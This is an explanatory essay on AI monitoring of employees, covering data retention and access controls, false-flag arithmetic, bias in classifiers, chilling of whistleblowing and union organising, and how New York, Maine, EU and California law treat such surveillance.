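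Even data that doesn't record the content of someone's work can be used for a new purpose. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that hourly findings form a timeline of when a person works with an agent. Someone who uses one all day would generate about 2,000 entries in a year of 250 working days. A manager could use them to argue that she starts late or that AI does most of her job. The detector also runs with full rights over the computer, so a later version could read the files that this one ignores. Its code is public, so a works council's expert can check what it does, but the expert would also have to confirm that the company installed the published version.

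### Controlling what the company keeps

Short retention limits how far back an employer can look when it has a new question. The company takes 48 images of Ines's screen a day, or about 12,000 a year. If it deletes them after 30 days, it holds about 1,000 at a time. When the head of claims asks in October who has been slow since January, the company will have deleted most of the images from that period.

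Deleting old images doesn't stop a company from putting the images it collects from now on to a new use. It also doesn't remove what the company has already worked out from the old images, such as Ines's risk score, unless the company deletes that too. Some thefts are discovered only after months, so investigators have a fair reason to want longer records. A company can keep the images attached to an open case and delete the rest, though it may then be tempted to open more cases to keep more images.

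Separated access means that no single person can both see the data and connect it to an employee. The security team might see records under a number, while someone outside the team holds the list of names, much like the gatekeeper in the airlines' flight-data programmes. The head of claims would then have to persuade two people. This protection fails if both report to a director who wants the answer, or if someone sets the permissions wrongly, as happened at Meta. Screenshots also often show the person's name.

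Logging searches creates a record of who looked at whose data, when and why. A log can't stop a search, and it is useless if nobody reads it or if the person searching can edit it. With AI, one instruction to a model can search the data of all 900 employees at once and leave a single line in the log, so the log needs to include the description the analyst gave the model. Anyone checking it could then see that the search had changed from "client data sent to personal email" to "screens showing no claims work".

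An outside auditor can do that checking. Suppose the company's analysts run 2,000 searches a year, ten of them for a purpose staff were never told about. An auditor who reads 100 searches chosen at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and would have to read just over 500 to reach 95%. Even a 40% chance could be enough to protect Ines, because in the earlier example it raises the expected cost of breaking the promise from 20,000 to 160,000, well above the 50,000 the company would gain.

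An audit works only if the auditor reports to someone the employer can't silence, such as the works council, since a finding that only the director sees has little consequence for the company. An auditor also can't find what the log doesn't record, such as a copy that someone exported with administrator rights. Meta's data was open to staff within about two months of the launch, so a yearly audit could easily have come too late.

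None of these safeguards stops an employer from openly changing its purpose. Ines's company could announce in January that screenshots will now count in performance reviews, relying on the "other legitimate business purposes" in its policy. A works agreement or union contract could require the company to apply a new purpose only to data it collects afterwards, and to delete data gathered under the old one. It could also bar the company from using leak-detection records in any dispute about performance, much as the US aviation regulator ruled out most enforcement use of flight data. A manager who has already seen the screenshots could still look for another reason to discipline Ines, but would have to find evidence for it elsewhere.

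## How often AI flags are wrong, and whether they silence lawful speech

Even if an employer keeps every promise about its monitoring data, it will flag innocent people. The number depends more on how rare the misconduct is than on the software. Some of these people will be doing things the law protects, such as reporting wrongdoing or organising a union.

### More than 50 wrong flags for every right one

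A hypothetical bank has 10,000 staff who send 500,000 messages a day, 10 of which break a bank rule. Its classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, flags 90% of the violations and 0.1% of all other messages. Each day it correctly flags 9 messages and wrongly flags about 500, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The classifier flags 0.1% of harmless messages, but 98% of the messages it flags are harmless. These figures are easy to confuse, and an analyst who knows only the first may assume that a flagged employee is almost certainly guilty.

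A vendor could honestly advertise this classifier as 99.9% accurate, since it gets 501 of the 500,000 messages wrong. But a program that never flagged anything would get only 10 wrong, making it 99.998% accurate. A buyer needs to know what share of the flags are right and what share of the violations the software catches. Both figures have to come from an ordinary day's messages, because a test set in which half the messages are violations would make the same classifier's flags look almost perfect.

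The share of flags that are right also depends on the number of violations, which no employer knows exactly. If there were 100 a day instead of 10, about 15% of the flags would be right. With 10 a day, half of the bank's flags would be right only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about one in 55,000 harmless messages.

A second check can remove most of the wrong flags if it makes different mistakes from the first. For the table, I assume that the second check keeps 90% of the right flags and 5% of the wrong ones. The narrower target is outgoing messages with client data attached. I assume there are 5,000 of these a day, containing 6 of the 10 violations.

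| What the bank does | Right flags a day | Wrong flags a day | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every message once | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| Adds an independent second check | 8.1 | 25 | 24% |
| Adds a second check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 8.1 | 262 | 3% |
| Checks only outgoing client data, once | 5.4 | 5 | 52% |
| Checks only outgoing client data, twice | 4.9 | 0.25 | 95% |

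The situation in the third row is a danger when the second check is another language model, because both models may take the same sarcastic sentence literally. A different kind of check, such as whether a client file left the building, is more likely to be independent. Narrowing the target means the bank no longer looks for four violations a day, but it reduces the number of harmless messages that analysts open from 500 to 5.

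### What a wrong flag costs an employee

Five hundred wrong flags a day come to 12 or 13 a year for each of the bank's employees, assuming 250 working days. If they fell at random, hardly anyone would get through a year without one. In most cases the employee would never find out, because an analyst would see that the message was harmless and close it. But if the message was about a hospital appointment, a stranger would still have read about her health.

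At five minutes each, reviewing 509 flags takes 42 hours a day, which is more than five full-time analysts can do. A bank that employs two will hurry them, and hurried analysts tend to either accept the model's conclusion or dismiss everything. Even if they correctly dismiss 98% of the wrong flags, 10 innocent people a day go on to the next stage, or 2,500 cases a year.

People who are wrongly flagged then have to explain themselves. Ines, the insurance clerk, could probably clear up a flag on yesterday's message in a minute, but she would find it much harder to show in October what she meant by a joke in March. Where the software adds each flag to a running risk score, an analyst who dismisses a flag also has to remove its points, or it will keep counting against her.

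California recently passed a law against letting AI discipline or fire people without human oversight, according to Lansing. The law would prevent the worst outcome, an automatic dismissal, but a wrong flag can also lead a manager to deny someone a promotion or trust them less, and nobody has to record either as discipline.

### Whose messages are flagged wrongly

Wrong flags probably affect some groups more than others. The best-known evidence comes from related tools, not workplace products. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African American English. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI, though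 they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google found in 2020 that a toxicity-scoring model gave higher scores to sentences that merely mentioned certain disabilities.

These programs were simpler than current language models, which probably handle dialect and context better, so the figures don't apply to a product an employer might buy today. But they show that a classifier can work well on average and badly for one group. At the bank, an employee whose messages were wrongly flagged at twice the usual rate would get about 25 wrong flags a year.

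An employer can check whether its system wrongly flags one group more often than another, but it needs a large sample. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages from one group and 0.2% from the other, a sample of 1,000 harmless messages from each would produce about one wrong flag and two, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of 50,000 from each would produce about 50 and 100, which is unlikely to be chance. Analysts would have to read only the flagged messages, so the work is manageable. But the company would need to know who belongs to which group, and staff may reasonably not want to disclose that they are autistic or learned English as adults.

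### Why leaks, whistleblowing and organising look alike

A classifier works from what is in a message, and the difference between a crime and a protected act is often somewhere else. Imagine three clerks at Ines's company, each of whom asks a colleague to send something to a personal address and to keep it quiet:

| | Theft | Whistleblowing | Union organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clerk wants | A client list | Copies of claims the company wrongly refused | Colleagues' phone numbers and pay |
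| Who will receive it | A rival insurer | The insurance regulator | A union official |

All three messages describe secretly giving internal information to an outsider. If anything, secrecy is more natural in the two lawful cases, because those clerks fear retaliation. A human investigator could ask what the information was for, but the model would have to infer it.

The usual descriptions of a dangerous insider also fit many innocent employees. Gelman and colleagues list resentment towards the organisation and financial hardship among the characteristics of insiders who cause deliberate harm. People who organise over low pay often have both. If 200 of the 900 staff at Ines's company resent it, including all nine potential thieves, then 191 innocent people show the same warning sign. For insiders who wait for an opportunity, the list includes high intelligence and a calm demeanour, which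 many honest clerks also have.

Blanche, the ethics adviser, considers the silencing of lawful speech a more serious risk than weak consent. She argues that monitoring of communications may mark dissent, whistleblowing, grievances and union activity as anomalous, and that people whose messages are scored for "positivity" won't feel able to use their rights. She gives no data, but her argument is plausible because lawful speech can overlap with what monitoring treats as anomalous.

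The law protects some of this speech. Most private-sector employees in the United States may discuss pay and organise whether or not they have a union, and whistleblower laws there and in Europe forbid retaliation for certain reports. The protection is stronger for reports to a regulator than for conversations with a journalist or an outside expert. It also tends to help only after an employer has punished an employee, who then has to show that her speech was the reason. A risk score built from dozens of signals makes that harder to show, since the company can attribute the punishment to the other signals.

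### OpenAI's search for leakers

In February 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI uses a version of ChatGPT to look for people who talk to the press. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives this version the text of news stories about the company's internal affairs. The tool has access to internal documents and to employees' Slack messages and email. It finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

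The Information's report relied on one unnamed person, whom the tool evidently did not deter from talking. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and the company has not made public what is special about the version. The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that answers questions using Slack messages and company documents and could serve this purpose.

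A search for the source of a leak has a better starting point than a classifier that reads everything, because a leak has already happened. But most people with access to the leaked information are still innocent. If 200 employees could open a file and one of them passed it on, the other 199 are innocent. If the team then keeps only those who have been in touch with outsiders, and 20 remain, including the leaker, the other 19 are likely to be people whose jobs involve talking to outsiders. And if the leaker heard the information in a meeting and had no access to the file, all 200 are innocent.

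A dispute at OpenAI later that year shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from legitimate outside contact. On 1 October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, the investigation began after a September news story about the design of Astra, a new model. The security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside AI-safety researcher.

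The researchers deny this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate a security incident involving its AI agents. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites the three researchers' open letter, which says Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

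CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* reports that OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told journalists that the pattern of misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, and it denied in an internal memo that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It has not said which policies the researchers broke or what information they mishandled, and no outside body has tested either account.

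None of these reports connects the special ChatGPT with the dismissals, so the case is not evidence of how accurate that tool is. It does illustrate the problem of context, because a message from Korbak to METR would look much the same whether or not it went beyond what his managers had authorised. According to the letter, internal policies on the incident "were being developed in real time". If so, even a careful human reviewer would have had trouble applying them.

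### Evidence that monitoring chills speech

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech or action because they expect someone to be watching. The deterrence model predicts this effect. An employee deciding whether to write to colleagues about unpaid overtime weighs what she would gain against the chance of being flagged and the loss that would follow. If complaining is worth 30 to her and she fears a loss of 1,000, she will stay silent once she puts the chance above 3%. A thief who would gain 100 and fears the same loss will keep stealing until the chance reaches 10%. Lawful complaints are easier to deter than theft because most of the benefit of complaining goes to other people.

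That prediction assumes that employees believe a complaint could be punished as severely as a theft, and that they respond to small risks. If Paternoster's 30% threshold holds in offices, risks of a few percent would do little to silence complaints or deter theft.

Few workplace experiments have tested whether AI monitoring silences lawful speech. The closest evidence comes from Schlund and Zitek's brainstorming study, in which students produced fewer ideas when they believed an AI was monitoring them. That is a loss of lawful speech of a sort, but annoyance or distraction may have caused it more than fear, since the same students were quicker to criticise the monitoring when the researchers invited comments. They had no jobs to lose, so the study can't show whether an employee with a grievance would dare to criticise the monitoring.

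Outside the workplace, Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the press revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. Penney measured behavior but could not control who heard the news, and readers who fear a government may differ from employees who fear a manager.

PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed 520 American writers in 2013, and about one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking on a topic because of surveillance. People who choose to answer such a survey may be more worried than most. Pew's and Hertel-Fernandez's workplace figures measure how many people are monitored, not how many keep quiet as a result.

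The remaining evidence is anecdotal. *Bossware Comes to California* draws on the experiences of 25 workers in fields including health care, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning and hospitality. According to Lansing, the report treats monitoring software as a tool that weakens workers' power and helps employers defeat unions. But the coalition of research and labour organisations that gathered the accounts campaigns on the subject, and the accounts can't show how many other workers went silent.

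The OpenAI letter is anecdotal too. The three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They were well placed to hear such fears but also had an interest in reporting them. If they are right, the fear came from the dismissals and the lack of explanation, and would have arisen without any AI.

An employer that installed monitoring office by office to test deterrence could also test whether it silences lawful speech, by comparing how many people in monitored and unmonitored offices used the ethics hotline, filed grievances or contacted a union representative. A drop could mean less wrongdoing or more silence. Complaints to regulators, which the company doesn't see in advance, would help distinguish the two. If internal reports fell while outside complaints held steady or rose, silence would be the more likely explanation.

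### What security teams can do about it

Security teams can fairly answer that the danger is real. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports the disclosure and says former employees weren't surprised. Free Press Journal reports that authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging the room. A company facing this kind of spying can't simply stop looking for it. But a model that reads Slack messages would not detect a microphone, so the incident is a better argument for searching rooms than for reading everyone's chats.

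Defenders also say that people, not software, decide what happens after a flag. Human review does prevent many wrongful punishments, if the reviewers have time and can see the context. It does much less to prevent a chilling effect, because whistleblowers fear the review itself. A clerk who writes to a colleague about wrongly refused claims may worry that the message will reach the head of claims, whether a model or an analyst reads it first. She would have more reason to speak if reviewers didn't report to the managers under discussion and had to close lawful complaints without passing them on.

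Narrow triggers do more to protect lawful speech. Software that reacts only when client data leaves the company would not flag employees for discussing pay or complaining about a manager. The gain comes partly from the arithmetic in the table and partly from employees being able to know which conversations the system does not cover. Gelman and colleagues recommend adjusting the tools to relevant psychological and behavioural signs. Opening files without permission is a reasonable trigger, but triggers based on psychological signs such as resentment would flag organisers again.

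Even a narrow trigger will catch whistleblowers, because they often copy documents. The remedy is a protected channel that the company excludes from monitoring, such as an ethics hotline, a regulator's address or a named lawyer. A thief gains nothing by sending a client list to the regulator, so the exclusion barely weakens security. It also has to cover the preparation, because software that flags a clerk for copying refused claims can expose her before she sends her report.

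An employer could write down which staff may talk to which outside experts and what they may share. Both sides in the OpenAI dispute would have benefited from such rules. The researchers asked the company to keep its commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the organisation, and the company agreed with that recommendation in its memo. Staff would have less need for private chats if an auditor had an agreed right to see sensitive material, and a reviewer who found a message to that auditor would know it was allowed.

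## Where the law separates permitted monitoring from unlawful surveillance

An employer that gives whistleblowers a protected channel and limits who can see a flag has gone further than most laws require. New York and Maine mainly require employers to give notice. European law also requires monitoring to be proportionate, meaning necessary for a legitimate aim and no more intrusive than the aim requires. The European Union and California also prohibit some kinds of monitoring even when the employer discloses them.

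Suppose Ines's insurance company doubles the rate of its screenshots to one every five minutes, or 96 per person in an eight-hour day. A model classifies each image, and the company announces that the software is meant to deter data theft. This monitoring would be lawful in New York after one signed form, but hard to defend in much of Europe.

### Notice in New York and Maine

US federal law does little to stop private employers from monitoring employees, and it imposes no general duty to tell them about it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of calls and emails but allows it where one party has consented. US courts often find consent when an employee has read the monitoring policy and keeps using the system. The Act also lets a company that runs its own mail server read the messages on it. Federal labour law forbids employers to spy on union organising,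 but this protection doesn't cover the other things employees do on their computers.

New York also requires private employers that monitor calls, email or internet use to tell their staff. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*2*, they must give each new employee a written notice, get an acknowledgement, and post the notice where monitored staff can see it. The notice must state that the employer may monitor employees' calls, emails and internet use "at any and all times", using any legal method.

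Ines's company could comply with a notice that doesn't mention screenshots, the model or data theft. A notice that broad covers any tool the company might buy, so Ines couldn't tell from it whether the company logs opened files or keeps a running risk score. The word "deterrent" has no legal effect, because the statute doesn't require the employer to state a purpose.

The statute exempts processes that manage the type or volume of email or internet traffic, don't target a particular individual, and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A filter that blocks every outgoing message with a virus would be exempt. Software that adds points to Ines's risk score almost certainly wouldn't be, because it targets her individually. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and the maximum penalty is $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one.

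Maine's law is newer and somewhat stricter. It took effect on 29 July 2026, according to the Maine Department of Labor's *Maine State Labor Standards* (2026). Employers must tell job candidates about surveillance during the interview process and give current employees written notice every year. JD Supra's *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* notes that New York requires notice to employees when they are hired, but not to applicants. An applicant who learns about the monitoring at the interview can still easily turn the job down.

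Maine also limits what employers can do after giving notice. Employees may refuse to install tracking software on their own devices, and the employer can't punish them for refusing. Employers may not use audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home, car or property unless the job's duties require it. This rule could matter to Ines, who works from home two days a week, but it is unclear whether screenshots count as audiovisual monitoring. Bernstein Shur's *What Maine Employers Should Know About New DOL Guidance* warns that the Department of Labor's interpretations may change when it makes formal rules.

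Maine's legal definition of surveillance excludes security cameras and location trackers in company vehicles. The Maine Department of Labor's workplace poster, *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026), lists a maximum fine of $500 per violation. Employees can't sue under the law themselves.

### Proportionality in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Employee consent rarely counts as one, so employers usually rely on a legal obligation or on their "legitimate interests", which have to outweigh the employee's interests and rights.

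The GDPR also requires employers to state a specific purpose, collect only the data that purpose requires, delete it when they no longer need it, and tell employees about all of this. An employer that uses the data for an incompatible purpose breaks the law. This gives some legal force to promises that American employees mostly have to take on trust. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

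The European Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction extends beyond the EU, set out the main test for monitoring messages in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages for about a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and dismissed him.

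The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, but the European court found, by eleven votes to six, that they had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. They hadn't properly checked whether the company had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring, or that it might read the content of his messages. The judgment states that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". National courts now have to consider six factors:

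| Factor in *Bărbulescu* | How the screenshot software does |
|---|---|
| Did the employer clearly tell staff in advance? | Well, if the announcement mentions the screenshots and the model |
| How much does it monitor, for how long, and who sees the results? | Badly, with 96 images of content per person per day and no end date |
| How good are its reasons, especially for reading content? | Fairly well, because insurers hold clients' private details |
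| Would something less intrusive work? | Badly, since the company could check outgoing client files instead |
| What happens to the employee, and does the employer use the results for its stated aim? | Depends on whether the images stay out of performance reviews |
| What safeguards protect the employee? | Depends on who has access and when the company deletes the images |

Good notice therefore helps the company on one factor and partly on the last. The company's biggest problem is probably that a less intrusive alternative exists. If it fears the theft of client lists, it can monitor those lists, and it would have to explain what a picture of Ines's whole screen adds. It might answer that a thief can retype a client list into a personal webmail window, which a check on files would miss. That would be a reason to take a screenshot when someone opens webmail beside a client record, but not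 every five minutes.

In July 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of a web developer whose employer had dismissed him for doing private work during working hours. The employer had told staff that it would log internet traffic and use of its systems, then installed a program on his work computer that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The court refused to let the employer rely on the recordings because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty when it installed the program.

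The announcement in that case would have satisfied New York's law. But it didn't mention keystrokes, so the German court treated the recording as covert. Ines's company would be in a better position if it described the screenshots openly. In Germany it would also need its works council's agreement or a ruling from the conciliation committee.

In December 2024 the French data-protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 over software that measured periods without keyboard or mouse activity and took regular screenshots. The regulator objected that the screenshots could capture private emails or passwords. The company wanted to measure working time and productivity, a weaker reason than protecting clients' data. It had also filmed its staff continuously, with sound, so it is unclear what the fine for the screenshots alone would have been.

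### Hidden cameras and warehouse scanners

European law allows covert monitoring in narrow circumstances. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket's monthly losses had grown from about €8,000 to nearly €25,000 in five months. The manager told staff about new cameras at the entrances and exits but not about others aimed at the tills. The hidden cameras showed employees stealing, and the company dismissed 14 people.

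The European Court of Human Rights held by fourteen votes to three that the Spanish courts had acted properly in accepting the footage. The losses were serious, and the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect theft. The cameras filmed an area open to the public, ran for only ten days, and produced footage that few people saw. Telling staff about the cameras might have defeated their purpose. The court added that a slight suspicion of theft would not justify hidden cameras.

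Ines's company couldn't use this judgment to defend hidden screenshots from all 900 employees, but it might be able to defend ten days of hidden screenshots from the few people who had opened a client file that later turned up with a rival. It couldn't call either practice a deterrent, because the employees wouldn't know about it.

The same principles apply when staff know their employer is measuring their work. Employees in Amazon's French warehouses scan each item they handle, and the scanners recorded how fast they worked and how long they were inactive. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in January 2024 for an "excessively intrusive" system. The regulator objected to the speed and inactivity measures themselves, and to Amazon keeping all the data and statistics on every employee for 31 days.

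The European Data Protection Board's *Employee monitoring* explains that Amazon didn't need every detail of a month's scanner data to schedule, assess or train its staff. Amazon disagreed with its €32 million fine, and a French court cut it to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court still considered the breach "serious negligence" because Amazon had stored so much data for longer than was justified.

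The clearest lesson for other employers is therefore about retention. Ines's company keeps a year of screenshots, which at the new rate is about 24,000 images for her alone. The company might justify keeping the few images attached to an open investigation, but it is hard to see what purpose the rest would serve.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Proportionality depends on the circumstances, so an employer with a good enough reason may win. People who think some monitoring is wrong whatever the reason want a rule without that balancing. The EU adopted one in its AI Act of 2024, which since 2 February 2025 has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

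The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way someone types. A call centre therefore can't use voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but the ban doesn't cover software that labels the sender of a chat message "distressed" based on its wording. This distinction is hard to justify on grounds of dignity. The colleague who wrote to Ines about his divorce loses as much privacy when a model infers his mood from his words as when it infers it from his voice.

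The AI Act also treats AI that monitors and evaluates employees' performance and behaviour as high-risk. The screenshot software very probably qualifies. Employers that use such a system will have to tell affected workers and their representatives beforehand, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employees will also have a right to an explanation when the system's output leads to a decision that seriously affects them.

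These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR still gives European employees some protection in the meantime.

### California's four laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on work and AI on 30 September 2026. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes them as the first of their kind in the country. None had taken effect by early December 2026.

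| Law | What it does | Starts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1883 | Bars AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotional states or collect neural data | 1 January 2027 | Up to $500 per violation |
| AB 1331 | Bars monitoring in workplace bathrooms | 1 January 2027 | Up to $500 per violation |
| SB 947 | Bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone | 1 July 2027 | $500 per violation |
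| SB 951 | Adds details about AI to the existing notice of mass layoffs | 1 January 2027 | Up to $500 per day, under the existing law |

New California laws generally take effect on 1 January unless they specify another date, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. This rule determines the start dates for AB 1331 and SB 951.

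AB 1883 goes further than the European ban in one respect, because it is not limited to biometric data. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), covers any tool that collects employees' data or communications and uses AI to recognise, infer or predict an emotional state. Using such a tool to label a chat message "distressed" would therefore break the law in California, though it falls outside the EU's ban. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the law more narrowly, as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data.

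The safety exception is less clear. The law leaves employers free to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", and for other purposes if the tools fall outside the ban. An employer could read this as permission to detect a driver's anger for safety reasons. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reads it more narrowly, as allowing safety tools only if they don't infer emotions or collect neural data. A court may have to settle the question.

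An earlier version of the bill would have prohibited much more. California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in May and describes a ban on inferring who takes part in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. The bill's author cited heat maps that Whole Foods used to track which stores were at high risk of unionising, and a product said to offer a "union vulnerability index".

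The signed AB 1883 drops this ban, and SB 947 only partly replaces it. SB 947 bars employers from using an automated system to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. An employer that calculates which clerks are likely to join a union, but takes no action against them, doesn't seem to break that rule, although federal labour law might still apply. Clerks who learn about these calculations could still be deterred from speaking up.

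CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill also covered other employee-only areas and time off duty, while the signed version covers only bathrooms. Employees may leave monitoring devices outside when they enter one. Employers may still record one-time entries and exits, and may require staff to carry a badge if it has no camera, microphone or AI.

SB 947 matters most to employees flagged by the screenshot software. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must first have a person corroborate the decision. The employer can't use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive written notice that the system was the main basis for the decision, and can ask for a description of the data it used about them.

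These rules would help Ines, but they leave two gaps. The reviewer may corroborate the flag with the same data that produced it. An analyst could look at the same screenshot, agree that it shows a client file beside a webmail window, and never ask whether Ines's manager had approved the transfer. The law also doesn't define "primarily". If the company decides that the flag was only one factor, it sends no notice, and Ines may never learn that software started the case. But once someone shows that the company used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the company has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

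European law is stricter about heavy reliance on automated output. The GDPR generally gives people a right not to face a seriously harmful decision made solely by automated means. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. Having an analyst who routinely accepts the model's conclusion would therefore be a weaker defence for an employer in Germany than in California.

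SB 951 adds to the notice that larger employers must give 60 days before a mass layoff (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). It doesn't regulate monitoring. If AI is a substantial cause of the layoff, the notice must list the jobs affected, the functions the employer will automate, and the type of AI. Suppose Ines's company used her screenshots to train a model that settles claims, then dismissed 60 clerks. The notice would have to describe the tasks the model would take over, but not where its training data came from.

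### Whether California requires notice of monitoring

None of the four laws requires employers to tell staff about monitoring before it starts. According to LegiPlex, a bill called AB 1221 would have required written notice at least 30 days before an employer introduced a surveillance tool, including what data the tool would collect and why. LegiScan's *CA AB1221* records that the bill failed in February 2026.

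California does require some notice under an older law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, which has fully covered employees' data since 2023. Businesses above certain size thresholds must tell people what categories of personal data they collect and why, and must give notice again if they want to use the data for an incompatible purpose. The Act doesn't cover government agencies or most small firms, and Ines may learn no more from a notice about "internet activity" than she would from New York's form.

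Combined with SB 947, this means that some Californian employees could first hear about the software in the letter that dismisses them.

### Changing one detail at a time

The table shows how the answers change if Ines's company uses the same software differently. The New York column covers only the monitoring law.

| What the company does | New York | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
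| Announces the screenshots and uses them only to find leaks | Lawful with the required notice | Doubtful, because a narrower check might be enough | Lawful |
| Hides the software | Up to $500 for a first offence | Unlawful unless it has a serious, specific suspicion | Breaks the privacy act if the company is large enough |
| Later ranks clerks by speed from the archive | No rule | Probably unlawful, because the purpose has changed | Needs a new notice if the privacy act applies and the new purpose is incompatible |
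| Labels a clerk "anxious" from the words on her screen | No rule | Outside the AI Act's ban, but very hard to justify under the GDPR | Prohibited from 1 January 2027 |
| Dismisses a clerk on the flag alone | No rule | Generally prohibited | Prohibited from 1 July 2027 |

Calling the software a deterrent matters legally only in Europe and, to a lesser extent, California, where the stated purpose limits later uses. New York's law would not stop the company from announcing the software as a deterrent and later using it to rank its clerks.

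### Objections to the California laws

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the May version of AB 1883. They accepted the need for some guardrails but argued that a blanket ban on inferring emotions would also prohibit legitimate tools. Their examples, listed in the Assembly's analysis, were systems that detect unsafe driving, software that plans warehouse jobs by analysing how staff walk, anti-theft cameras that also film employees, and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers.

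The signed law meets some of these objections. It no longer mentions how people walk, and it includes the safety clause, though that clause is unclear. A camera that detects someone putting stock in a bag remains legal because it infers no emotion. A camera that flags people who look nervous would probably be illegal, but banning it does little harm to security, since many honest people look nervous and most of the flags would be wrong.

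The objection about customer service is harder to answer. Employers may keep software that flags insults, because it identifies words, but software that scores warmth goes beyond that. The Assembly's analysis describes a tool used on call-centre staff for the insurers MetLife and Humana. It checked for a happy and receptive tone and reported to supervisors which workers it had corrected most. Burger King would face the same problem in California if it scored its workers' tone of voice, but it could still legally count how often they said "please" and "thank you".

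Supporters answered that such tools are unreliable as well as intrusive. A coalition that included the California Federation of Labor Unions argued that emotion software may miss cultural differences in expression and wrongly label some people's speech "aggressive". It also objected to constant monitoring that can draw on heart rate, sweat and eye movements. More accurate software would weaken the reliability argument but not the objection to intrusion, because it would reveal more about what employees feel.

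The California Farm Bureau, which represents farmers, objected more broadly. Its *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says AB 1883 severely restrains monitoring of productivity and worksite access and lets employees sue. The signed text restricts such monitoring only if the tool infers emotions or collects neural data. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that an amendment removed employees' right to sue, which leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

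The Farm Bureau also complains that SB 947 burdens low-risk uses of automated systems. The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, argues in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that human oversight is needed to prevent abuses. The central duties apply only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone, which is not low-risk for the employee, and checking one case takes little time. Employers have a better complaint about the undefined word "primarily", since a company that misjudges its meaning and so fails to send a notice breaks the law.

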